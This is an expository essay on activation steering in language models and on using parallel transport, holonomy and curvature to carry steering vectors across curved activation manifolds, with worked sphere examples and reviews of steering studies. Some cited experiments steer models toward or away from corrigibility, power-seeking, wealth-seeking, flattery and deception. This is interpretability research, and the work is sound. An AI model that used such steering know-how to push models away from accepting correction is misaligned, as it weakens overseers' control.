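# Parallel transport of steering directions across curved representation spaces

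## Steering vectors, curved activation spaces and the question of consistency

Activation steering changes what a neural network does while it runs, without retraining it. A researcher finds a direction in the network's internal numbers that goes with some behaviour, such as politeness or a preference for quick rewards, and adds a vector pointing that way, called a steering vector, to those numbers as the network computes. Usually the same vector is used for every input, whatever internal state the input produces. This would be harmless in a flat space, just as an arrow pointing north-east is the same arrow everywhere on a flat map. On a curved surface, the same vector can point along the surface in one place and off it in another. For example, an arrow that lies along the ground in Paris would point partly into the sky or into the earth if it were moved unchanged to Beijing. Networks seem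 to represent some things on curved surfaces, and differential geometry has a rule, called parallel transport, for carrying a direction from one point on such a surface to another. Whether this rule is useful for steering is an open question, partly because a direction can stay "the same" in more than one sense.

### From activations to a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the state at each token position is a list of numbers called an activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Each of its activations is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a steering vector is an arrow in that space.

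One of Braun's examples concerns short-sightedness about rewards. The model reads a question offering 10 dollars right now or 100 dollars after a week, with the options lettered A and B, and Braun fills in the answer. One copy of the text ends with the letter of the impatient choice, the other with the letter of the patient one. Braun records the activation at that last letter, after layer 13, in both copies and subtracts the patient one from the impatient one. A single difference of this kind contains a good deal of accident (the difference between the letters A and B, for a start), so Braun does the same for 250 questions and averages. Write b for the activations that show the behaviour and a for those that don't, and the result is

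v = mean(b) − mean(a),

the difference of means. To steer, one replaces the activation h at the chosen layer by

h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength, as in the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026). A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Braun adds the vector at every step of text generation, and the later layers then process the shifted activation in the ordinary way.

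According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, Contrastive Activation Addition (Braun's method) averages over many pairs, and Inference-Time Intervention works on attention heads, which are components inside a layer. These variants differ in how they obtain v and where in the network they add it, but v does not depend on h in any of them.

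The usual justification for using a fixed steering vector is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that concepts correspond to single directions in activation space. Of the properties Braun distinguishes for such directions, the relevant one here is universality, meaning that the direction is the same in every context. For example, actor minus actress is roughly parallel to husband minus wife. Braun thinks the strong version of the hypothesis, in which nearly all features are universal, is almost certainly false for models of this type, but sees plenty of evidence that some features come close. A fixed steering vector requires universality only for its own concept, across all the inputs it will be applied to, so its use doesn't depend on the strong version.

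### Curved sets of activations

Universality fails for the days of the week, and a diagram can show how. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. A straight line between two distant days crosses the loop's interior. When they moved the activation along such a line, the model's probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes more of it went to unrelated words than to any single day. Moving the activation along the loop took the model through the days in sequence.

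If the loop were a perfect circle with the days evenly spaced, the direction "one day later" would turn by about 51 degrees with every day. By Thursday it would have turned 154 degrees from its Monday direction, so adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector at Thursday would push mostly back towards Wednesday. Real loops are less regular. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that the weekday loop in another model also weaves through a third dimension, which a flat plot hides. They also found loops for colours and dates of the year, and a bending curve for the years of the twentieth century, along which the points fell almost perfectly in chronological order (a rank correlation above 0.99).

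A *representation manifold* is the smooth, possibly curved surface of lower dimension on or near which a set of activations lies. The weekday loop is a one-dimensional example. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that real activations are unlikely to lie exactly on a smooth manifold. As a check, it proposes estimating the dimension of the set in small and in larger neighbourhoods. If the estimates differ a lot, there is no single well-defined manifold there. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses the geometry without claiming that a true smooth surface exists, since its data for each task are a few hundred facts in about 21 paraphrases each. The loop of Wurgaft and colleagues is a smooth curve fitted through seven averages. Such a curve can always be drawn, but this one is supported by the model's sensible behaviour at the points in between.

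The *tangent space* at a point on a manifold is the flat space of directions in which one can move along the manifold from that point, such as a line for a curve or a plane for a surface. The directions perpendicular to it form the normal space. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) use this split to examine how much of a network's representation is curved. If an activation is a sum of independent concept directions, each with its own strength, then changing a concept's strength moves the activation along the manifold, and the activation, as a vector from the origin, lies in its own tangent space. By contrast, the vector from the origin to a point on a sphere around it is entirely normal. In three language models, the tangent part held most of the content that the researchers' readout tool could translate into words. The exception was arithmetic,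 where keeping only the normal part improved the readout in one model and keeping either part alone hurt it in another. The researchers acknowledge that the split is approximate, but it suggests that curvature matters for some concepts and hardly at all for many others.

Two more definitions complete the vocabulary. A *metric* is a rule giving lengths and angles of tangent vectors at each point. For a surface sitting in ordinary space, the obvious metric is the one it inherits from that space, though one may choose another. If G(x) is the matrix that encodes the metric at the point x, a path γ running from time 0 to time 1 has length

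L = ∫ √( γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt,

which is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, each measured by the local rule. A *geodesic* is the straightest path on the manifold, and over short distances the shortest. With the flat metric, where G is the identity matrix everywhere, geodesics are straight lines. On a sphere they are arcs of great circles, the routes that long-distance aircraft roughly follow. The two kinds of distance can differ a good deal in practice: *Curveball Steering* (2026), using a metric learned from activations, found many regions where the geodesic distance was far larger than the straight-line one.

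### Walking on a sphere

The sphere is the easiest curved surface to calculate on, and some steering methods actually use one. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes SphericalSteer, which rescales an activation to length one, moves it along the unit sphere and then restores its old length. (With 4,096 numbers that sphere has 4,095 dimensions, so it is a far roomier surface than the weekday loop.)

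A tutorial for Geomstats, a software library for geometry, starts from cities on the globe. Adding a vector to the position of Paris gives, in general, a point that is not on the earth's surface. So addition and subtraction both need a replacement. The *exponential map* replaces addition: start at a point, set off in the direction of a tangent vector, and follow the geodesic for a distance equal to the vector's length. The *logarithm map* replaces subtraction: given two points, it returns the tangent vector at the first that leads to the second. It undoes the exponential map only within a certain range, as *Riemannian MeanFlow* (2026) spells out, and within that range its length is the geodesic distance. For the unit sphere, *Intrinsic Riemannian Cross-covariance for Manifold-valued Random Objects* (2026) has both in closed form. With ‖v‖ for the length of v and θ for the angle between p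 and q,

Exp(p, v) = cos(‖v‖) p + sin(‖v‖) v/‖v‖

Log(p, q) = (θ / sin θ) (q − cos θ · p).

On the unit sphere, the point p = (1, 0, 0) lies on the equator at longitude 0, and q = (0, 1, 0) lies a quarter of the way round to the east. The logarithm of q at p is (0, 1.571, 0), which points due east and is as long as a quarter of the circumference. Plain subtraction gives (−1, 1, 0), with length 1.414, and the midpoint of the straight line from p to q is 0.707 from the centre, below the surface. The point opposite p has no single logarithm, because every direction out of p leads there after half a turn.

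Now let v = (0, 1, 0), which points due east at p, and use it as a steering vector by adding it unchanged at every point of the equator. At longitude φ, its eastward component is cos φ and its component pointing out of the surface is sin φ.

| Longitude | Part of v pointing east | Part of v pointing out of the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 |
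| 180° | −1 | 0 |

At 90 degrees the vector points straight out from the sphere, so a method that rescales to length one afterwards would cancel it completely. At 180 degrees it is tangent again but points west. Even at p, adding half of v causes a small error, because it lands on (1, 0.5, 0), which is 1.118 from the centre. The exponential map corrects this error by giving (0.878, 0.479, 0), a point on the sphere. It can't correct the other two problems, because it takes a tangent vector as its input, and v isn't tangent at 90 degrees. Projecting v onto the tangent space first doesn't help either, because the projection is zero at 90 degrees and still points west at 180.

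None of this is visible in flat space, where, as *Riemannian MeanFlow for One-Step Generation on Manifolds* (2026) notes, Exp(x, v) is x + v and Log(x, y) is y − x. The difference of means is then the logarithm from mean(a) to mean(b), and the steering step h + αv is the exponential map at h applied to αv. The vector is computed at mean(a) but added at h. Moving it between those points changes nothing in flat space, so nobody writes the move down. On a curved surface, the move has to be defined. Parallel transport is one way to define it, though the result can depend on the route.

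### Three kinds of consistency

The *local steering direction* at a point in activation space is the direction that produces the desired change there. Suppose someone finds this direction at one point and carries it to another by some rule. Calling the result consistent could mean three different things.

*Path consistency* means that the result of carrying the direction does not depend on the route. It depends only on the rule and the space, so one can establish it without looking at the network's output. *Local consistency* means that the carried direction agrees with one estimated at the destination, for example by taking a difference of means over inputs whose activations lie nearby. *Behavioural consistency* means that the carried direction has the same effect on behaviour at the destination as the original had at the start. A person who steers a model wants behavioural consistency and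 cares about the other two mainly because they help to predict it. They are weak predictors, since none of the three implies another.

Ordinary steering shows that path consistency alone is weak evidence that a steering method works. A fixed vector is the same by every route, so it is perfectly path-consistent, but along the equator it differs from the local "east" almost everywhere. Fixed vectors also have uneven effects. Braun tested them for 36 behaviours and found that on some inputs steering moved the model's preference away from the target, more often for some behaviours than for others.

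Local consistency would establish path consistency only if the carried direction matched the local estimate along every possible route, since all routes to a point would then give the same direction. An experiment tests only a handful of routes. Local consistency doesn't guarantee behavioural consistency either. A difference of means gives a direction that separates two groups of activations, but later layers may make little use of that direction, or may respond strongly to a push in one place and weakly to an equal push in another. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the weekday experiments, acknowledges in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* that the geometry of representations and the geometry of behaviour need not align at all. Wurgaft and colleagues found that they did align for weekdays, with a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the loop of activations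 and distances along the corresponding loop of output probabilities. For months, the correlation was 0.89. These results cover particular tasks and don't justify assuming the same alignment for a concept such as honesty.

Steering vectors that have the same effect on behaviour can point in different directions, because the later layers barely respond to many directions. If a small step along some vector leaves the output unchanged, adding that vector to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves this for small steps and then tests it on five traits in two models. For each trait, the researchers compared the difference of means with a second vector, the direction in which the activations from the same prompts vary most. In the most striking case, sentiment in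 a Llama model, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. The steered outputs differed by 0.19 standard deviations, just under the 0.2 that the researchers count as negligible. This measure compares the two steered outputs with each other, so it would also be small if neither vector had changed the output much, which is a real concern when the vectors point in partly opposite directions. Braun's result is less dramatic and perhaps safer, in that steering vectors built from seven styles of prompt pointed in distinct directions and worked about equally well. If two routes to the same place produced different vectors, which would be a failure of path consistency, the model's output might therefore not reveal it.

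## Evidence that the best steering direction changes from place to place

A steering vector is usually an average, which can hide large disagreements among the differences being averaged. Braun took one difference from each of 250 pairs of prompts and measured their *directional agreement*, the average cosine between these differences and their mean, the steering vector. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement went with larger steering effects and with fewer inputs on which steering backfired. Steering backfired on about a third of all inputs, and the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%.

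Agreement was modest even where steering worked well. Braun also divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of their mean. This ratio is 1 if the differences are parallel, and it grows as they cancel each other. It was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least steerable. If the differences have the same length, which was roughly the case, the average cosine between a difference and the steering vector is one divided by this ratio. So a typical difference was about 60 degrees away from the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than 75 degrees for the least steerable.

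Braun concludes that a single added vector is too simple for many behaviours, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The measure doesn't include the location of the activations, so the scatter doesn't show that the right direction depends on location. The scatter has at least four possible causes, and only two involve the shape of a surface.

### Noise, mixtures, bending and intrinsic curvature

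One possible cause of the scatter is sampling noise. If every difference is the same vector s plus random noise perpendicular to s, a ratio of 4 requires noise nearly four times as long as s. Averaging 150 pairs shrinks the noise about twelvefold, to about 0.3 times the length of s, which gives the average a cosine of about 0.95 with s. Braun found that vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 for most behaviours. The scatter is therefore about what a single direction with a lot of noise would produce, but a mixture of several directions would converge just as well, since random subsets contain the same mixture. Braun's test rules out serious noise in the averaged vector but doesn't show why the individual differences scatter.

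Another possibility is that one label covers several things, each with its own direction. With answer letters, for example, the difference contains "B minus A" when the target answer is B and "A minus B" when it is A. Earlier work that Braun builds on attributed most of the variation between inputs to this effect. Braun sees it as one case of a more general disagreement between directions.

The two geometric causes are bending without intrinsic curvature and intrinsic curvature itself. A rolled sheet of paper shows the first. If you draw parallel arrows on the sheet and roll it up so that they run around the roll, they point in different directions in the room. Rolling doesn't stretch the paper, and unrolling it makes the arrows parallel again. A sphere has intrinsic curvature, so no part of its surface will lie flat without stretching or tearing, and someone confined to the surface could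 detect the curvature by measuring lengths and angles. A fixed vector in the surrounding space fails on both surfaces, so you can't tell from its failure which kind of surface you have. The distinction matters a great deal for parallel transport, which on the roll amounts to drawing parallel arrows on the flattened sheet.

### One vector for each cluster

*Curveball Steering* tests whether the steering direction depends on place by grouping activations from layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The activations come from questions about corrigibility, which means willingness to accept modification or shutdown. Each question offers a corrigible and a non-corrigible answer, lettered A and B. The researchers grouped the activations for the non-corrigible answers with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points into the same cluster, and computed a separate difference of means for each cluster,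 using the matching corrigible activations. In a two-dimensional plot, the cluster vectors lie well away from the global vector and form groups of their own. In similar plots for seven other behaviours and traits, the grouping was generally clearer for questions with lettered answers than for tones such as humour or sadness.

The researchers designed a steering method to exploit this variation. It uses kernel principal component analysis to give each activation 20 new coordinates, each a polynomial of degree two or three in the original ones. The method moves the activation along the difference of means in the new coordinates and converts the result back approximately. It also adds back the part of the activation that the 20 coordinates missed. A straight line in the new coordinates is generally a curve in the original ones, so the size and direction of the step depend on the starting point.

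The researchers compared this with a fixed vector in Llama and in Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, where they steered at layer 22. The first four rows of the table show the largest increases in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. The rows for tones show increases in a judge model's score out of 100.

| Target | Fixed vector, Llama | Fixed vector, Phi | Curved path, Llama | Curved path, Phi |
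|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 2.9 | 47 | 14.9 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 0.6 | 24 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 2.1 | 17 | 93.4 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 2.3 | 28 | 6.7 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 61 | 26.1 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 85 | 28.2 | 75 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 85 | 19.5 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 90 | 37.9 | 90 |

The curved path did better on seven of the eight comparisons with lettered answers, sometimes by a lot. On the eight tone comparisons, the fixed vector won four and tied one, and it was far ahead for rudeness in Llama. The fixed vector also won on corrigibility in Llama, the case shown in the main cluster plot, so large differences between cluster vectors didn't guarantee any gain from adapting to them.

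The answer letters could also explain the groups in the plot. The researchers shuffled which letter carried which answer. If they recorded the activations at the answer letter, as Braun did, k-means may have sorted them by letter. Clusters in which the non-corrigible answer was A would then give vectors containing "B minus A", the other clusters would give the reverse, and the vectors would fall into groups on either side of the global vector. This would also fit the clearer grouping for lettered questions.

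Clustering on only one side of each pair is also a problem. An activation may land in a cluster partly because of peculiarities that its corrigible partner doesn't share. Subtracting the cluster's mean subtracts those peculiarities too, so the cluster vector tilts towards the middle of the data even if the true direction is the same everywhere. Clustering by the question alone would fix this, but more data wouldn't. Sampling noise is less of a concern because the dataset has more than 2,000 corrigibility questions, though excluding it would require a comparison with random groups of the same size. The cluster plot therefore can't exclude a mixture under one label, and it can't distinguish either kind of geometry.

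The directions in which the paper's own method moves each activation also fall into groups. This is weaker evidence, because a fitted polynomial map will produce varying directions whether or not steering the model requires them.

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of usefulness, because it chooses among cluster vectors during steering. The method sorts attention-head activations with the target behaviour into two to six clusters, does the same for those without it, and pairs the clusters so that the resulting vectors agree in direction as closely as possible. It then picks one vector for each input, for example the nearest cluster's. The researchers tested this in six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones,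 so that a model can't do well by refusing to answer. It rose by an average of 9.9%, and by up to 23.5%, over the best method with a fixed intervention.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a concept occupies several distinct regions of activation space. The concept might equally occupy one curved surface that the clusters divide into patches, and choosing among several vectors would help in that case too. The gain makes pure noise an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the concept occupies separate regions or one curved surface.

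Even if steering vectors from different places really differ, they may work equally well, so the difference alone doesn't show that the best direction changes. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to their steering vectors, and the outputs changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The added vectors had length one, so how demanding this test was depends on how long the steering vectors were. Still, a useful check would be to apply each cluster's vector to the inputs of every other cluster. If a vector from a distant cluster works as well as the local one, the angle between them matters little in practice.

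### Moving the mean of a distribution

Corrigibility is hard to define, and nobody knows what the correct activation for "slightly more corrigible" would be. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution (a bell curve). The researchers choose both values and give Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from the distribution. The model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a histogram. After about 100 numbers, this histogram closely matches the distribution, so the researchers know which mean and standard deviation an activation should represent.

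They first kept the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700. The activations formed a smooth curve with a clear bend. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 produced a second curve. They also trained linear classifiers to tell neighbouring means apart. A classifier trained on means of 300 and 350 did worse the further along the first curve they applied it. The direction that separates a lower mean from a higher one therefore changes along the curve, though a direction that is good for reading a quantity isn't always good for changing it.

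The steering experiment started from activations for a mean of 300 and aimed for a mean of 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 brought the mean of the output to 500 but made the distribution much too wide. When Sarfati and colleagues instead moved the activations along a curve fitted through the average activations for the intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

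The straight push fails because its halfway point isn't on the curve for a standard deviation of 100, and the later computation turns that point into a broad distribution. If the model mixed the two end distributions equally, the result would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. But averaging the logarithms of the two bell curves would give another bell curve with a standard deviation of exactly 100. Straight paths therefore don't always widen a distribution, and the widening here depends on how this network encodes distributions.

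The model also produces broad distributions without steering. When the mean of the list switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the output mean moved quickly, but the spread grew at first and took about 300 more numbers to return to its proper value. So the width that a straight push adds by accident resembles the width of the model's output when it is uncertain which distribution the numbers come from.

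This is the cleanest of the experiments. Only one quantity varies along the curve, so a mixture of behaviours is an unlikely explanation, and noise wouldn't put the activations in such a regular order. The failure also shows up in the output, where the right answer is known. The experiment establishes that the curve bends. A curve has no intrinsic curvature, because you can straighten a piece of string without stretching it, and the loop of weekdays has none either.

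Varying both the mean and the standard deviation gives a two-dimensional sheet, which could be intrinsically curved. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether an activation's position is a starting point plus one shift for the mean and another for the standard deviation, with the two shifts in separate sets of directions. The predicted positions didn't match the real ones. If they had matched and the two sets of directions were perpendicular, the sheet would have been intrinsically flat, like the roll of paper. The mismatch means the sheet could still be curved, but it doesn't prove that it is. Polar coordinates on a flat table fail the same test, because the shift produced by a change of angle depends on the distance from the centre.

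### Where one fixed vector works

Many behaviours respond well to a single vector. For Braun's six most steerable datasets, steering backfired on between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vector. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with one vector per behaviour at layer 15. For personality traits such as extraversion, steering scored an average of 90.8 out of 100, against 87.9 for asking the model to play the part. For undesirable tendencies such as flattery and deception, steering scored 71.3 and asking scored 69.4.

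The same method did badly on public figures such as Marie Curie, scoring 51.4 against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge that isn't already active. If so, choosing the direction more carefully for each place might not help. Steered answers were also less coherent, averaging 49.3 over all trials against about 88 for prompting. A fixed vector can evidently express a trait across many questions while making the answers worse in other ways, which a score for the trait alone won't show.

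*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a different explanation of why steering fails. Across 24 families of two-way concepts, steering with a difference of means worked better the more closely the concept lined up with the model's final readout, the step that turns an activation into scores for the next token. The readout is nearly linear, so adding a vector d to an activation h changes the scores by roughly the same amount whatever h is. A vector may then fail everywhere because the readout barely uses its direction. The approximation is most plausible in late layers, where little computation remains, and in some of the tests steering worked only there. These results don't contradict the bent curve in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, but they mean that a failure of fixed steering isn't by itself evidence that the space is curved.

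### What the curvature measurements measure

*Curveball Steering* supports its geometric reading with the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance, which should be near 1 in flat space. The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and then reconstruct them. They measured geodesics by their length after reconstruction but straight lines by their length in the compressed coordinates, so the two distances are in different units. If reconstruction doubled every length, the ratio would be 2 everywhere in a perfectly flat space. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't even show that the space is curved.

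Measuring both distances in activation space would help, but only up to a point. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) gives the relation for short distances as

t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12,

where t is the straight-line distance, r the distance along the surface, and κ a measure of how sharply the surface bends in that direction. A quarter turn around a roll of paper of radius 1 gives the same two distances as a quarter turn on the unit sphere, so the comparison detects bending but can't tell the two surfaces apart.

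*Curveball Steering* also tests the two methods on artificial data on patches of spheres, where the researchers could set the curvature. The methods performed similarly on gently curved patches, but on strongly curved ones the fixed vector pushed points far off the surface. The geometry certainly caused the failure here. But a sphere is both bent and intrinsically curved, and separating the effects of the two would have required a comparison with cylinders.

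*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* estimates curvature from the share of local variation that falls outside the main local directions. This share is on the order of 0.00001 at all layers, which supports straight-line approximations within a small neighbourhood but does not show whether the space is flat over longer distances. Every smooth surface looks flat from close up. A round patch of the Earth with a radius of about 100 kilometres would give the same value, even though the tangent planes at Paris and Beijing are different.

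A direct test for intrinsic curvature requires fitting a surface of at least two dimensions and calculating its *sectional curvature*, which is the curvature of the two-dimensional surface spanned by two tangent directions at a point. It is 1/r² for a sphere of radius r and zero for a rolled sheet of paper. *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025) calculates it on surfaces with ten coordinates, which give 45 pairs of coordinate directions at every point. Each value depends on how the fitted metric changes from place to place, so the results are very sensitive to errors in the fit. The steering experiments in *Curveball Steering* and *The Shape of Beliefs* don't include this calculation, so they don't establish whether intrinsic curvature is present.

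### Curvature of a loss function

Some steering papers use the word "curvature" for something else entirely. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, start from a loss, a number that is low when the model does what one wants. Theirs is the negative logarithm of the probability of a chosen first word, such as "Great" for a positive tone. They then ask how the average loss L changes when one alters the steering vector v by a small amount δ:

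L(v + δ) ≈ L(v) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The vector g contains the slopes, and the matrix H, called the steering Hessian, contains the second derivatives. Directions in which H is large are "sharp", meaning small changes to the vector along them can alter the output a lot. In 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest.

None of this requires a curved set of activations. On a flat plane, the loss 100x² + y² has second derivatives of 200 and 2, so it curves 100 times more sharply along x than along y. Conversely, if the loss were a linear function of the activation, its Hessian H would be zero even if every activation lay on a sphere.

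However, loss curvature adds a fifth reason why the best direction may change from place to place. In the example, the loss falls fastest along the x-axis at the point (1, 0) and along the y-axis at (0, 1). These directions are at right angles even though the surface has no curvature of any kind. In a network, later layers that respond differently to different activations could have the same effect. Wang and colleagues argue for choosing a vector by input, and they compare the best steering direction to the gradient of a fixed loss, which varies from one input to the next.

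## Parallel transport, curvature and dependence on the path

On a curved representation manifold, moving a steering vector from the point where it is computed to the point where it is added requires a rule. The standard rule is parallel transport, which carries a vector along a path while turning it no more than the surface requires. It is fairly easy to compute, but on a surface with intrinsic curvature, two paths between the same points can give different vectors.

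### Step, project, repeat

*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) gives an algorithm for parallel transport. It starts with a path divided into short steps and a vector tangent to the manifold at the beginning of the path. At each step, the algorithm moves the vector unchanged to the next point, as one would in flat space. The vector now sticks slightly out of the tangent space there, so the algorithm removes the part perpendicular to that space. This projection shortens the vector a little, so the algorithm rescales it to its previous length. It repeats these operations until it reaches the end of the path.

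The equator of the unit sphere shows why the projection must be repeated along the path. If the east-pointing vector (0, 1, 0) is moved from longitude 0 to longitude 90 degrees and projected only there, the result is the zero vector. If it is instead projected every ten degrees, each projection points exactly east and has length cos 10°, or 0.985, which is then rescaled to 1. After nine steps the vector is (−1, 0, 0), which is due east at longitude 90. Without rescaling, its length would fall to 0.87 over nine steps of ten degrees but only to 0.99 over ninety steps of one degree, and the loss vanishes as the steps shrink.

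### The equation behind the recipe

With infinitely small steps, the recipe becomes a differential equation. Let v(t) be a tangent vector at each point of a path, where t is the position along the path. The ordinary derivative dv/dt, taken coordinate by coordinate in the surrounding space, may point partly out of the surface. The *covariant derivative* keeps only the part that lies in the tangent space:

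∇ₜv = Proj(dv/dt).

Parallel transport along the path means that

∇ₜv = 0.

The vector's coordinates may still change, but the change is always at right angles to the surface. For a given path and starting vector, the equation has exactly one solution.

*Topological insulators and geometry of vector bundles* (2020), a set of lecture notes for physicists, explains that in mechanical terms the equation means the vector keeps its length and doesn't spin about the line perpendicular to the surface. Foucault's pendulum is a physical example. The turning earth carries the pendulum around a circle of latitude, and nothing twists its swing about the vertical, so the line of the swing undergoes parallel transport. A transported steering vector is like this line, while a fixed one is like the axle of a freely mounted gyroscope, which keeps its direction in space as the earth turns.

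One can also write the equation without any surrounding space, using n coordinates x¹, …, xⁿ on the manifold itself:

dVⁱ/dt + Σ Γⁱⱼₖ (dxʲ/dt) Vᵏ = 0,

with the sum running over j and k. Here Vⁱ is a component of the carried vector and dxʲ/dt is the speed of the path in the j-th coordinate. The numbers Γⁱⱼₖ, called connection coefficients, correct the components for changes in the coordinate directions from point to point. They don't have to vanish in flat space. If you walk around a table and describe a distant landmark's direction as "outward" or "sideways" from the table's centre, the description changes although the direction hardly does. The coefficients for polar coordinates make the necessary correction.

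A *connection* is a rule for when a vector carried along a path counts as unchanged, and the coefficients Γ encode this rule. A manifold can have many connections, but *Lecture Notes on General Relativity* proves that a metric determines exactly one that preserves lengths and angles and is torsion-free, meaning that its coefficients are symmetric in j and k. This is the Levi-Civita connection. On a surface with the metric it inherits from the surrounding space, this connection agrees with the projection rule. We use it here, although other connections are also useful.

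The preservation of lengths and angles takes one line to check. If V and W both undergo parallel transport along the same path, their inner product changes at the rate

d⟨V, W⟩/dt = ⟨∇ₜV, W⟩ + ⟨V, ∇ₜW⟩ = 0.

Two perpendicular steering directions therefore remain perpendicular after transport, and each keeps its original length. This doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour, since steering vectors of equal length can still have unequal effects at different points.

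A geodesic is a path whose direction at each point is the parallel transport of its starting direction. On a two-dimensional surface, any vector can therefore be transported along a geodesic by keeping its length and its angle with the path constant. In higher dimensions, the angle doesn't determine the vector's direction, but geodesics are still enough to compute the transport. *Parallel Transport with Pole Ladder* (Pennec, 2018) analyses a method that uses only geodesics and their midpoints, without connection coefficients.

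### A triangle on the sphere

The points A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0) on the equator and C = (0, 0, 1) at the north pole form a triangle on the unit sphere. *Black Hole Information and Thermodynamics* (2018) uses the same three corners to illustrate transport. Each side of the triangle is a quarter of a great circle, each corner is a right angle, and the triangle covers one eighth of the sphere. We start at A with a unit vector pointing east and parallel transport it all the way around the triangle.

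| Leg | Vector's direction relative to the path | Vector on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, along the equator | Straight ahead | (−1, 0, 0) |
| B to C, up to the pole | 90° to the right | (−1, 0, 0) |
| C to A, down to the equator | Straight back | (0, 0, 1) |

The vector leaves A pointing east and returns pointing north, so it has turned by 90 degrees even though it never rotated within the surface along the way. This net change around a closed loop is called the loop's *holonomy*. The unit sphere has curvature 1, and the triangle covers an eighth of its total area of 4π, so curvature times area is π/2, or 90 degrees, which equals the turn. The same rule holds for a region of any shape on the sphere, and *Topological insulators and geometry of vector bundles* derives it by cutting the region into tiny patches and adding up their turns.

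The triangle also shows path dependence. If you carry the original vector directly from A to the pole, it stays at right angles to the path and arrives as (0, 1, 0). If you carry it through B instead, it arrives as (−1, 0, 0). The two results are perpendicular, and the transport rule gives no reason to prefer either. *Theory of Gravitational Waves* (2016) treats path dependence as equivalent to the change in a vector carried around a loop, since going out by one route and back by the other makes a loop.

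The result of transport still depends on the path even when every move follows a shortest path. All three sides of the triangle are shortest paths, but carrying the same direction straight from A to C gives a different result from carrying it to B and then to C. A steering method that moves an activation in stages, carrying the steering direction along, would end up with a direction that depends on the intermediate stops.

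Holonomy also doesn't distinguish between turns that differ by a multiple of 360 degrees. Relative to the ground, a Foucault pendulum in Paris turns clockwise by about 271 degrees in one rotation of the earth. On a sphere of radius 1, the cap north of Paris has an area of about 1.55, which corresponds to an anticlockwise turn of 89 degrees. The two turns differ by 360 degrees, so they give the same final direction. The equator encloses an area of 2π, which corresponds to a full turn, so a vector carried around it returns pointing in its original direction. One loop without holonomy is therefore poor evidence that a space is flat, and several loops of different sizes would be a much better test.

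### Small loops and the curvature tensor

On a two-dimensional surface, one number at each point describes the curvature. In more dimensions the turn depends on how the loop lies in the manifold and on which vector one carries around it. The *curvature tensor*, a table of numbers R at each point, covers all the cases. Consider a small four-sided loop whose sides point along the tangent vectors A and B (no longer the corners of the triangle), with side lengths δa and δb when A and B have length 1. Carrying a vector V around the loop changes it by

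δVⁱ ≈ δa δb Σ Rⁱⱼₖₗ Vʲ Aᵏ Bˡ,

where the sum runs over j, k and l, and the approximation becomes exact in the limit of very small sides. The left-hand side is the i-th component of the change. On the right, Vʲ are the components of the carried vector, Aᵏ and Bˡ describe how the loop lies, and δa δb is its area if the sides are perpendicular. The numbers Rⁱⱼₖₗ depend only on the point and the connection. Swapping A and B means going around the loop the other way, so it reverses the sign of the change. If A and B are the same direction, there is no loop and no change. Textbooks disagree about the order of the indices, so anyone who copies the formula has to check the overall sign.

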